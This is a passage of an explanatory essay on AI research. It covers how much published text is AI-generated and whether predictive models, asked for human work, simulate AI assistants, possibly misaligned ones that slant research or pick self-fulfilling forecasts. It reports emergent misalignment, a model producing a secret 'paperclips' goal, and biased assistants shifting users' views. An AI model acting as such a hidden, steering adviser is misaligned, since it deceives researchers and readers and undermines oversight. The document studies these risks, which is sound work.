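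ICLR, another AI conference, makes its submissions and reviews public. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports the company's own analysis of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 meeting. Pangram classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Of the roughly 19,000 submitted papers, 9% had more than 50% AI text, and several hundred appeared to be entirely AI-generated.

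In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a separate detector on human reviews from 2021 and on imitations by a DeepSeek model, then applied it to later years. It flagged 2 of 1,937 ICLR reviews from 2022 and 392 of 1,961 from 2025, or 20%. For the journal *Nature Communications*, the 2025 share was 12%. The near absence of flags in 2022 suggests that the detector rarely flags human reviews as AI-generated. Shen and Wang think it misses many reviews that people wrote and then polished with AI. The ICLR organisers called the accuracy of such systems "far from perfect" and forwarded a review only if two detectors both classed it as entirely AI-generated.

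Peer review also breaks the worked example's assumption that few autonomous texts carry a human byline. Under that assumption, a byline almost ruled out an autonomous author. But a conference assigns each review to a person, and the review appears as that person's work even if a model wrote every sentence. The byline therefore gives no evidence about who wrote the review, and the probability of an autonomous author stays at 8.3%, or is higher with a prior closer to the one in Emi's data. "Fully AI-generated" isn't quite the same as autonomous, however, since a reviewer may have given the model detailed notes.

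Conferences also openly distribute autonomous text. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, where an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers under full review in less than a day. The organisers clearly labelled each review as AI-generated. A single conference can therefore add thousands of autonomous texts to a category that people used to write alone, and a model can only tell them apart with any confidence by the label.

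News has a lower share of AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) applied Pangram's detector to 186,000 online articles from American newspapers published in summer 2025. The detector classified about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated, with higher rates in small local papers and on topics such as the weather. In the *Washington Post*, *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. Disclosure was also rare. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of the authors hadn't disclosed any AI use.

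| Text | What counts | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy papers (Saad and Ting) | Any trace in wording, even from a grammar check | 54% in 2025, 87% in early 2026 |
| Biomedical abstracts (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Any trace in wording | 53% in 2025, 68% in December 2025 |
| NeurIPS position papers (NeurIPS) | Detector flags at least half the windows | 28.5% in 2025, 70.5% in 2026 |
| ICLR reviews (Shen and Wang) | Detector classes the whole review as AI | 20% in 2025 |
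| US newspaper articles (*AI use in American newspapers*) | Detector finds partial or full AI generation | About 9% in summer 2025 |

The newspaper figure is close to the one-in-eleven level from the worked example, and the others are well above it. But papers, reviews and news articles make up a small part of a language model's training data, and scientists who study AI may be unusually willing to use it.

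### How much of an assisted text comes from the AI

The category "assisted authors" includes both a researcher who used AI to fix her commas and one who rewrote a few lines of a draft the AI had written. Nearly all of the astronomers who disclosed AI use said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing. That may be typical of assisted authors, but people might also be more willing to disclose the uses they find least embarrassing.

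When researchers can see the whole writing process, they often find people asking AI for much more than copy-editing. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, paid 200 people to write short stories and 400 to write product pitches, and gave half of each group an AI assistant that they had to use at least once. Among those with the assistant, 91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers requested at least one complete draft. Only 3% of requests in the story study were for spelling or grammar checks. Paid volunteers writing a 300-word story have less at stake than scientists writing a paper, so the proportions are probably different for scientific papers. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that AI assistance mostly means copy-editing.

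Jo and Raghavan also offered half the participants bonuses for originality and the other half bonuses for technical quality. The writers offered bonuses for originality kept less of the AI's text word for word, but they still used the assistant. If a prompt describes a competition for original work, a good predictor should therefore predict less AI wording, though there would still be reason to predict an AI-assisted author.

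### Whether better work points to AI

The worked example assumes a tenfold advantage, and evidence on the real figure is mixed. The most relevant comparison is from alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared methods devised by AI agents with ideas from human researchers. The study, a project involving Anthropic, covered ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken opinion.

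For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up, then trained a small model for about 30 minutes. The agent's score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's behaviour and perfect behaviour the method had closed. A method was disqualified if it made the model significantly worse at general tasks. The agents could build on one another's results.

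Twenty-eight researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, contributed 30 ideas and had up to eight hours for each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. In all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents revised theirs repeatedly. The AI result is also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate performance. The researchers add that their participants may not represent the strongest people in the field, and that the result may not extend to research without a clear score.

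A further problem for the three-author calculation is that the study compares assisted people with autonomous systems and has no unaided group. The researchers could use AI assistants to find papers and write up their ideas, as long as the concept was their own, so they were assisted authors by the definitions used here. The study does offer some evidence on what the human contributed. Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one, and both sets of runs did about equally well. On tasks like these, a strong result may be at least as much evidence for an autonomous author as for an assisted one.

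Bayes' rule requires the chance that a typical text reaches the bar. The best of 150 attempts is a poor guide to that, but it may represent what gets published if people discard the other 149. The discarded attempts could also matter, because the agents wrote a short paper for each of their 1,601 methods. They cost roughly $4 an hour, whereas the human researchers earned $150 an hour. If such papers enter training text, they will raise the prior for autonomous authors in the field where the 2023 proposal was meant to predict humans.

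Other evidence, however, links AI text to weaker work. Emi found that ICLR submissions with more AI text received lower scores from reviewers, and the newspaper study found hallucinated claims 8.2 times as often in articles flagged as AI-generated. Neither finding shows that AI made the work worse, since people in a hurry may both use more AI and check less. But the correlation is enough to change a model's guess about who wrote a text. In a field where AI text usually accompanies weak work, asking for excellent work makes an unaided author more likely. In the AAAI-26 trial, by contrast, the authors and committee members who answered the survey preferred the AI reviews to human ones on technical accuracy.

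The direction of the effect therefore depends on the task and on what "quality" means in the request. Even a reversal wouldn't restore the old guarantee. If AI involvement halved the chance of reaching the bar instead of raising it, the priors in the worked example would still give a one-in-four chance that the author was an AI or had used one.

### Whether models make this inference

All of this describes what an ideal predictor should conclude. The GPT-3.5 essay credited to "an AI writer" was some evidence that a real model might do the same. Hubinger and colleagues reproduced the result on the same day, using settings that should make the output repeatable, but they later got different text and suspected that the model had changed.

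They suggest two explanations for why the model named Sophia as the author when the credit moved to the top. A credit at the end follows a page of the model's own writing, which the model may have classified as AI-written. Alternatively, credits at the bottom of articles may appear mostly in AI-written ones. If the first explanation is right, a long output could begin as a prediction of a person's writing and become a prediction of an AI's as the evidence builds up.

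Later work gives indirect evidence that models absorb the change in how people write. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) measured how well two models predicted the same people's writing before and after ChatGPT appeared. One was a small model trained only on text from before 2022, and the other was Llama 3, which is newer and larger. Of 2,100 people posting on Discord, 18% had clearly shifted towards writing that the newer model predicted better than the older one did. The newer model had evidently learned patterns that the older one lacked. But the data end in 2024, and nobody knows which of these people used AI. Better prediction of a style also doesn't show that the model attributes it to an AI.

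Asking a predictive model who wrote a text is an unreliable way to learn its guess, because the model predicts what the page would say. Fewer than 1% of astronomy papers in 2025 disclosed AI use, so an accurate predictor completing one should almost never mention AI, even if it treats more than half of them as AI-assisted. An experimenter would learn more by changing the date or affiliation in the prompt and checking whether the body of the text becomes more like writing known to be AI-assisted.

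## Whether predicting an assisted person means simulating the assistant

A model can predict an AI-assisted researcher without predicting the AI. For example, it may only have learned to write "underscore" more often. The assistance becomes dangerous if the prediction includes what an AI system would have contributed to the research and that system's aims make its contributions untrustworthy. The argument that both conditions can hold has four premises.

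1. A good predictor models the process that produced a text.
2. When a person works with an AI assistant, some of the assistant's choices reach the finished text.
3. To predict those choices, a model has to represent the assistant's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do and what it aims for.
4. Some of the assistants that the model considers plausible are misaligned, and they become more likely when the work requires more capable help.

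If all four are true, part of the output may reflect a misaligned system's choices even though it is presented as a human's work. The simulated assistant is the AI system whose contributions the model has to predict. It doesn't have to be a real product, and the prompt might never mention it.

### Modelling an assistant or copying its style

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a large language model simulates more than the author of a text. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a model that predicts their writing well has to represent something about those surroundings too. They expect a model to simulate the writer's immediate environment in more detail than distant things that hardly affect the text. An assistant open in the next window is part of that immediate environment and directly affects the text.

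Suppose a researcher asks an assistant how to test whether an AI system is hiding some of its abilities, and the next page of her paper describes the test the assistant recommended. A model will predict that page better if it can work out what the assistant would recommend. If it has learned only how assisted papers sound, it can match the tone but has to guess the test.

However, copying the style may be good enough most of the time. Pre-training rewards only accurate prediction, and most assisted text doesn't depend on a single recommendation. A model could learn the usual vocabulary, paragraph shapes and opinions of assisted papers as it learns the conventions of legal writing, without representing anybody who gives advice. Hubinger and colleagues consider whether language models are loose collections of heuristics, but set this possibility aside for models that perform at a human level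 or above, because they think a model should need some degree of optimisation to predict agents such as humans. Their argument is about very capable models and doesn't establish how any particular model works.

A model might also represent a single blended author, a researcher who has some of an assistant's habits. This would be simpler than representing two characters and their conversation, and it would seldom make the model much less accurate, because the conversation rarely appears in the published text. If models work this way, the blended author would inherit the habits of real assistants, good or bad. Users would be better protected from the habits of a hostile assistant that nobody has ever seen, because the model would have no particular reason to include those.

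Research on how models represent characters suggests that models do more than copy. In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues compare a pre-trained model to an author who has to understand a story's characters to continue it. In their example, a man's ex-colleague asks him to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that ending, a model has to keep track of what each person wants and knows.

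Their best evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and others reported in 2025. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. A model that had learned only the surface of the examples would only have written insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that a character who inserts security flaws when nobody asked for them may well be malicious, and malicious characters do other harmful things too. The broad effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, which fits this explanation, because following a request isn't evidence of malice.

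Models can therefore connect small choices in a text with the dispositions of whoever made them. A model would need this ability to predict an assistant's choices from its aims. But these experiments tested models that respond as the assistant, which is a different task from predicting a human who has consulted one.

Pre-trained models also seem to have the material for an assistant character before anyone trains them to play one. Askell and others showed in 2021 that a prompt containing fourteen sample conversations can make them work as rudimentary assistants. Lu and others (2025) found the "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that appears to encode its identity as an AI assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists in the pre-trained versions of these models, where it appears to represent helpful humans. This could be good news, because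 a model that simulates the assistant as a helpful consultant would be predicting something close to a human colleague. But Marks and colleagues think the growing supply of text about AI chatbots may gradually give later models a concept of an AI assistant to draw on.

People invented the assistant as a character when they wrote its lines in early training dialogues, so no mind lay behind the words. A model can still represent that character. Models predict fictional characters all the time, including badly written ones, and need only the regularities in what the characters say and do. Real assistants have since produced a great deal of text with regularities of its own. The fictional origin matters more where this text doesn't settle how an assistant would behave, because the model has to draw on something else, and stories about AI are an obvious source.

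In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, an assistant's preferences affected the words it predicted for a user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a message from a user who is about to toss a coin and will request a simple probability calculation if it lands heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. When the model continued the user's sentence about how the coin landed, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers. The pre-trained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

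This isn't quite the process in the argument, because nothing suggested that the user had help from an AI. One explanation is that later training spread the assistant's traits into text by other characters, which Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage". Leakage could distort a chat model's predictions of human researchers, whether or not those researchers use AI. The pre-trained model's even split suggests that it doesn't have this problem, but doesn't show what it would do if the prompt indicated that a researcher had consulted an assistant. To find out, an experimenter could change only the assistant's name in the prompt and check whether the advice in the predicted paper changes to match the named assistant's known habits.

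### What people leave in

The simulated assistant would matter much less if people removed the errors real assistants made. A researcher who rejects bad suggestions and keeps good ones produces a text that reflects her judgement, even if a machine wrote many of the words. How well this works depends on what people notice and how much they change.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured both in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 adults in the UK each responded to three political propositions by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on one of these responses, and the researchers asked the participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

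Participants edited 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI paragraph to their own. About half the time, they said this was because it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own version by then, so laziness is unlikely to explain the preference.

The researchers then had 10,017 other people rate the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. AI assistance changed the ratings for all 29 characteristics of the writing and the writer. On 100-point scales, it made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed better educated and richer. These results include the writers' edits and exclude the AI paragraphs that writers clearly liked less than their own.

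In a follow-up study with 669 writers, warnings about AI's effects on text made no reliable difference. Participants who saw a message saying, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme edited about as often as those who saw no message, and were about as likely to prefer the AI version. Most writers in the main study had said they didn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme, so people approved texts with changes they objected to in principle.

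People may take more care when a text is personal. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked 81 people to work on texts for which they cared about their own style, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Each participant wrote two texts alone and edited four AI drafts, spending at least two minutes on each draft. The researchers measured how similar the texts were in style using a language model trained to recognise authors.

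Editing made the drafts more like the participant's own writing and less like AI text. The edited drafts were still much closer in style to AI text than to what the same person had written alone, but participants, on average, rated them as just as representative of their personal style as their unassisted writing. The measurements may exaggerate the stylistic gap between the edited and unassisted texts, because the two came from different tasks.

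Participants did better with facts. They reported correcting factual content in about 31% of the drafts, and one participant replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". They could spot such mistakes because the drafts were based on details they had supplied. An editor without those details would have found it harder.

Editing therefore seems to work well against errors a person can recognise, but badly against a general slant. A misaligned assistant could introduce either into a research paper. An editor would probably catch a false claim about a well-known result, but might easily let through a tendency to overstate how promising one way of supervising AI is. That slant would look like the changes in confidence and emphasis that people approved in the political paragraphs.

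The participants in both studies had little at stake, and a researcher probably checks a proof more carefully than a volunteer checks a paragraph about politics. But the argument requires only that some of the assistant's choices reach the final text, and the evidence for that is strong. The evidence that harmful choices would reach it is much weaker, because the assistants in these studies weren't trying to hide anything from the writer.

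### When the assistant influences the editor

An assistant that favours a particular conclusion can change what the person wants to keep. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024) and published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Participants wrote short essays on questions including the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Some had an assistant, which the researchers had biased towards one side, that suggested how to continue their sentences.

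Participants' essays moved towards the AI's position, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most participants were unaware of the bias. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning them about it before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments for the same position. The researchers attribute this to people effectively writing the biased views themselves, which is known to change attitudes.

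This is closer to a misaligned assistant than the editing studies are, because the system pushed for a conclusion that the writer hadn't chosen. It also undermines the idea that human judgement is a fixed filter. If a researcher's views move towards an assistant's while she writes, she judges its next suggestion by a standard it has already influenced. However, an essay on the death penalty has no correct answer to check against, whereas a mathematician can test a false lemma from an assistant. These results therefore apply better to the parts of research that depend on judgement, such as deciding which problem matters or how much an experiment proves.

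An AI system can have a similar effect without writing any of the text. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people viewed mock pages of search results, some of which included an AI summary. People who saw a summary reported opinions, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position than people who saw none. If they had then written about the issue in their own words, a model would have predicted their text better by inferring the summary's content.

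### Known assistants and unknown ones

Even if people keep most of what an assistant suggests, the result is dangerous only if the model predicts an assistant with bad aims. That depends on which assistants the model considers plausible, and these may differ from the ones that exist. The model might get some of its ideas from fiction. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a standard goal in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this goal. The example shows that a model can supply a misaligned AI from fiction when the context calls for one. It doesn't show how often a model would expect an assistant to have a secret goal, because the prompt had already said that there was one.

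A reasonable reply to the argument is that today's assistants are well known and mostly benign. If a prompt describes a paper from 2025, and assistants from that year could have helped write it, the simulated assistant is probably one of a few familiar products. The model's training text may contain a great deal of their output and many descriptions of what they do, so the simulation would depend little on fiction.

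For requests like this, the reply is convincing, but a benign assistant isn't necessarily neutral. Röttger and colleagues found that Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT mostly changed readers' impressions in the same direction, and never significantly in opposite directions. A model that predicts a typical assistant would probably reproduce their shared slant, which could make the research worse even with no hostile system involved.

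The reply becomes weaker as the request becomes more ambitious. If existing assistants couldn't have provided the necessary help, the model has to predict more capable ones, and there is less evidence about how they would behave. Setting the prompt at a later date has a similar effect. Hubinger and colleagues expect AI systems to become more powerful, so the later the date, the less unusual a request has to be before the model attributes the result to a deceptive AI.

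Predicting the use of an assistant adds little danger beyond using one, if the model accurately predicts the same assistant that people already use. Researchers already consult AI systems and act on the advice. But someone who uses an assistant directly can see what it contributed, question it, or ask a different one, while someone who reads a prediction sees only the finished text. Reading a prediction is more like reading a stranger's AI-assisted paper, which people also do every day.

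The reply fails when the model predicts an assistant that nobody has used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before accounting for the difficulty of the work, the model assigns a 98% probability to a familiar assistant, 1.5% to a stronger, benign one, and 0.5% to a stronger, misaligned one. All three are equally able to help with a modest request. With a demanding request, the familiar assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of providing the necessary help, and the stronger ones each have a 1 in 10 chance.

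| Simulated assistant | Probability for a modest request | Probability for a demanding request |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98% | 33% |
| Stronger and benign | 1.5% | 50% |
| Stronger and misaligned | 0.5% | 17% |

The demanding request makes the misaligned assistant more than 30 times as likely, although nothing in the prompt suggests bad intentions. This is because the familiar assistant is unlikely to have helped produce such work, so its probability shifts to the stronger assistants in proportion to how plausible they were at the start. Two times out of three, the model is now predicting something other than the familiar assistant, so experience with that assistant is not a reliable guide to the danger.

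The calculation assumes that the model distinguishes between assistants and infers which of them could have helped. A model that represents only a blended author would make less of this shift, or none. How the model works internally therefore matters most for ambitious requests. For modest ones, modeling the assistant accurately and copying its style would produce much the same text.

Hubinger and colleagues consider reducing the danger from AI authors by trying to exclude only misaligned AI systems, for example by conditioning on a world in which all the major laboratories build AI by a relatively safe method. They doubt that this can be the main safeguard, since people don't yet know well enough which method to specify, but they see some value in it as a backstop. This approach would also apply to AI assistants, and naming a familiar one in the prompt would be a smaller version of it. If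 the work is clearly too difficult for that assistant, though, the difficulty is evidence that the name is wrong.

### An AI adviser compared with an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues write that predicting a human who plans around an AI's strengths could be a similar problem to predicting an AI, "though potentially less bad". They don't explain why, and they aren't specifically discussing an AI that helps write the text. Still, there are good reasons to think an AI adviser is less dangerous than an AI author.

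An adviser has less control over a text than an author, who chooses everything in it. The adviser has to work with the question it receives, and the person can ignore its answer. She is also honestly trying to solve the problem, so if the adviser misleads her about one step, she will still try to get the rest of the paper right and may find evidence that the step was wrong. To deceive later readers, the adviser would have to get its message past someone who isn't cooperating and who may rewrite it.

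This advantage shrinks as the adviser becomes more capable. An adviser that can predict which suggestions a researcher will accept unchanged can pick the ones that serve its own aims. If it can make people write anything it chooses, it is in effect the author. The experiments on editing and autocomplete suggest that, at least on matters of opinion, an adviser can change what people write with far less than superhuman persuasion.

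A human name may also make readers less cautious. Someone who knows that an AI wrote a text can suspect all of it, but the reader of an assisted text doesn't know which parts to suspect and may trust the whole because it has a person's name on it. In another of their experiments, Röttger and colleagues found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more. Those readers were judging political opinions, and readers of technical work might react differently, but the result counts against relying on readers to be suspicious.

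AI advisers are also far more common than AI authors in many kinds of text, which could outweigh the smaller danger from each adviser. In the earlier invented example of estimating who wrote a text, people with AI assistance wrote 38 of the texts that reached the required quality, and AI systems wrote 4 on their own. If the same proportion of AI systems is misaligned in both groups, misaligned advisers are 9.5 times as common as misaligned authors. Advisers then pose less total risk only if each misaligned adviser is less than about a tenth as dangerous as a misaligned author.

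Adding a human byline to the prompt raises the ratio in the same example to 95 to 1. The overall danger is lower, but most of the remaining danger may then come from advisers.

### From proofreading to delegation

The argument applies most strongly when the assistant makes important decisions that the person can't easily check, and when the work requires more capable help than familiar assistants can give. Proofreading carries less risk, because a proofreader decides very little and a familiar assistant is enough to explain the result. Even so, Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that AI models alter the meaning of a text when people tell them to correct only the grammar.

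Comments on a draft also leave the writing to the person. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of an assistant that gave feedback to writers, including two that were sycophantic (they tended to tell people what they wanted to hear). The study found no significant difference between the versions in the quality of the final texts or how much people revised them. This is some evidence that a feedback assistant's dispositions have little effect on the result. But the estimates were uncertain, and a measure of quality wouldn't show whether the feedback had steered the content.

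Röttger and colleagues compare heavier kinds of help more directly. When the AI rewrote a paragraph that the participant had finished, readers' ratings changed by an average of 4.8 points on the 100-point scales, or 6.0 points when the researchers told the AI to "improve" the paragraph. The change was 10.2 points when the AI worked from a list of reasons, and 10.5 when it had only a number for how strongly the person agreed. Supplying a full paragraph therefore roughly halved the AI's influence.

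Autocomplete is harder to rank because the experiments measured different things. It contributes fewer words than a full draft, but its suggestions arrive before the writer has finished forming a view, and they changed what people believed afterwards. It therefore ranks above rewriting, where the person has at least committed to an argument before the assistant receives the text.

| Kind of help | What the assistant decides | How much of the argument survives |
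|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Spelling, grammar and an occasional word | Very little, since there are few choices and a familiar assistant could make them |
| Comments on a draft | Which problems the writer hears about | Little for routine comments, more if the writer can't judge the advice |
| Rewriting a finished text | Wording, emphasis and apparent confidence | Some, mainly as a slant that the writer doesn't notice |
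| Suggestions during writing | How sentences and arguments continue | A good deal, because the writer's own views may move |
| A draft from notes | Most of the wording and some of the reasoning | Most of it, unless the writer can check the reasoning |
| Delegation of the whole task | Everything except the request and the signature | All of it, since the assistant is the author in all but name |

This ranking assumes work of similar difficulty, but difficulty can matter more than the kind of help. If a person delegates a routine summary, the model can explain the result with a familiar assistant that has no reason to mislead anyone. A comment that solves a problem no human has solved suggests a much less familiar assistant.

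Counting the assistant's words can therefore understate its contribution. A researcher might ask a very capable system which of three projects to pursue, follow its advice, and write every word of the paper herself. The assistant would still have made the most important decision in the work, and a model that predicted the paper would have to predict that decision too.

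## When the predicted person consults the predictor itself

A person who works with AI may be consulting the same model that is predicting her work, or a closely related one. To predict her next page, the model then has to predict its own contribution, which is whatever it outputs.

Hubinger and colleagues first consider a model that predicts its own text rather than a person's. If the model concludes that it is continuing text it wrote, any continuation is a correct prediction, because whatever it outputs is what it would have output, so accuracy no longer limits what it writes. This can happen even if the prompt doesn't mention AI, since developers normally generate long texts by feeding a model's output back in as input, and the model may recognise it. Hubinger and colleagues think recognising such text is probably easier than producing text that nobody could recognise, because some things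 are easy to check but hard to produce, such as the factors of a very large number.

A model that predicts only its own next remark is useless, so developers will probably fix this problem for commercial reasons. They probably have less commercial incentive to fix a related problem, in which a model takes account of how its predictions will affect the world. This problem can arise when the person whose work is being predicted consults the predictor, and her work may still look useful.

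### How copying magnifies a small error

As an illustration, suppose a researcher has to decide whether a result is worth pursuing. Alone, she would answer yes with probability *h*. With an assistant, she copies its answer with probability *c* and otherwise decides for herself. The assistant is a predictive model that answers yes with probability *p*, which is its forecast of what she will say with its help. An accurate forecast has to satisfy

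$$p = cp + (1-c)h$$

If *c* is below 1, the only solution is *p = h*, so a perfect predictor gives the same forecast it would give if she worked alone, however often she copies it. If *c* equals 1, the equation reduces to *p = p*, and every forecast is accurate. The model could always answer yes or always answer no, and her own opinion would make no difference.

Real forecasts have errors. Suppose the assistant always reports a probability that is too high by *e*. If *a* is the actual probability that she says yes, then

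$$a = c(a+e) + (1-c)h, \quad \text{so} \quad a = h + \frac{ce}{1-c}$$

With *c* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.02, her answer shifts by 0.18, nine times the assistant's error, because the error feeds back into the forecast. A forecast that is two points too high makes her 1.8 points more likely to say yes. The assistant has to include that increase to predict her correctly, which raises the forecast again, and so on. The table shows the effect of the same two-point error on someone who would say yes half the time if she worked alone.

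| How often she copies | Forecast of yes | Actual rate of yes | Shift from unaided rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 52% | 2 points |
| 80% | 60% | 58% | 8 points |
| 90% | 70% | 68% | 18 points |
| 95% | 90% | 88% | 38 points |

In every row, someone who compared the forecasts with her answers would find only a two-point error. To detect the shift, they would need to know what she would have said alone. Only her independent decisions tie the result to her own judgement, so when she already copies most answers, copying slightly more has a large effect. Going from 90% to 95% copying halves her independent decisions and more than doubles the shift.

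There is some evidence that models make consistent errors about themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured models' behaviour in nine evaluations, such as whether they abandon a correct answer under pressure, and asked the models to predict the results. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models also reported rates of harmful behaviour that were on average 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

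The models were answering explicit questions about their own conduct, and a model may predict its contribution to a text better than it can describe itself. When the models answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation with their own behaviour was 0.28, slightly higher than when they answered about themselves. This suggests that a model may predict much the same text whether a person consulted that model or a similar one.

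Developers could try to correct the forecasts by retraining the model on what people wrote with its help. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, describes this as a cycle in which developers fit a model, people respond to it, and the data change. In the copying example, if the model's only fault is a bad starting forecast, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining error by *c*. For example, the model might start with a forecast of 80% for someone who would say yes 50% of the time alone. If she copies 90% of the time, the forecast is still about 64% after seven rounds. If she copies half the time, the error is almost gone by then. Retraining never eliminates a bias that returns in every round.

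Retraining can also change the behaviour that the model has to predict. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, which could improve the models' predictions of that behaviour but also changed it. The tuned models partly described how they had behaved before the fine-tuning.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a fixed point as a forecast that matches the forecaster's beliefs once the forecast has been made. If any change in the forecast produces a proportionally smaller change in the outcome, there is exactly one fixed point. This is why only one forecast is accurate for the researcher who copies less than 100% of the time.

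People may react more strongly than that. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast probability is *p*, the actual probability is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate for the same bank. If the newspaper keeps revising its forecast to match the probability that the last one produced, the forecasts move towards 10% if the first was below 60%, and towards 90% if it was above 60%. Whether the bank is likely to survive then depends on the first forecast.

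In a similar example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model predicts that a share price will fall, its users sell, and the price falls. The users would all have preferred the price to rise, but each is still better off selling after seeing the forecast. People may therefore bring about a predicted outcome they don't want, even if they understand what is happening.

Pre-training doesn't settle how a model should handle the influence of its own predictions. Those predictions had no effect on the historical text it learned from, so training didn't push it to account for such effects or to ignore them, and the text contains many examples of people considering how others will react to a forecast. Hubinger and colleagues think a model might follow the recursion of prediction and reaction for a few steps and then guess, which isn't necessarily dangerous. They worry more about a model that searches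 for whichever forecast will turn out best once people have reacted to it.

Such a model would not necessarily be honest even if only one forecast were accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the forecast with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays accurate once the person has seen it. Suppose the researcher copies the assistant's answer 90% of the time and otherwise decides alone, saying yes 60% of the time. The accurate forecast is 60%. But under the logarithmic score, which corresponds to the usual measure in language-model training, a forecast of about 99% has the highest expected score, even if the model has no preference for yes. She would then say yes about 95% of the time, and an almost certain answer is much easier to predict than a 60% one. In the paper's simulations of a simple setting, errors of more than 5 to 10 points were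 common.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that the same incentive could favour very predictable worlds, which are not generally good, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. People would refuse to act on a forecast that looked catastrophic, but that would only favour predictable futures that look good to the people reading the forecast. The danger remains even if, as the paper assumes, the model makes each prediction as accurate as it can without regard for later ones, because changing the world can make the current prediction more accurate.

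This danger is more speculative than the magnified error because it depends on a model choosing forecasts partly for their effects, while magnification requires only that people rely heavily on a model with a consistent bias.

Both problems are hard to detect by checking accuracy. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what developers can learn about all potential users from existing ones when both groups react to predictions. In the worst case, existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. A model could therefore do very well in tests on existing users and still be wrong about everyone else.

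### Recursion on purpose

Some alignment researchers have proposed building this kind of recursion deliberately. Paul Christiano imagines that a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. He can divide a hard question into easier ones, give each to a copy and combine the answers. Christiano calls the process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offers it as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement, though he acknowledges it has plenty of problems.

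Imitative amplification is a training method that aims at HCH. A person answers questions with help from a model, *M*, and developers train *M* to imitate the person's assisted answers. The person then answers more questions with the improved model, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes the assisted person as Amp(*M*) and explains that the process approaches HCH as its fixed point. The hope is that all the problem-solving in HCH comes from humans. HCH's safety still depends on who those humans are and how they answer, because they could adopt a bad policy by accident or on purpose.

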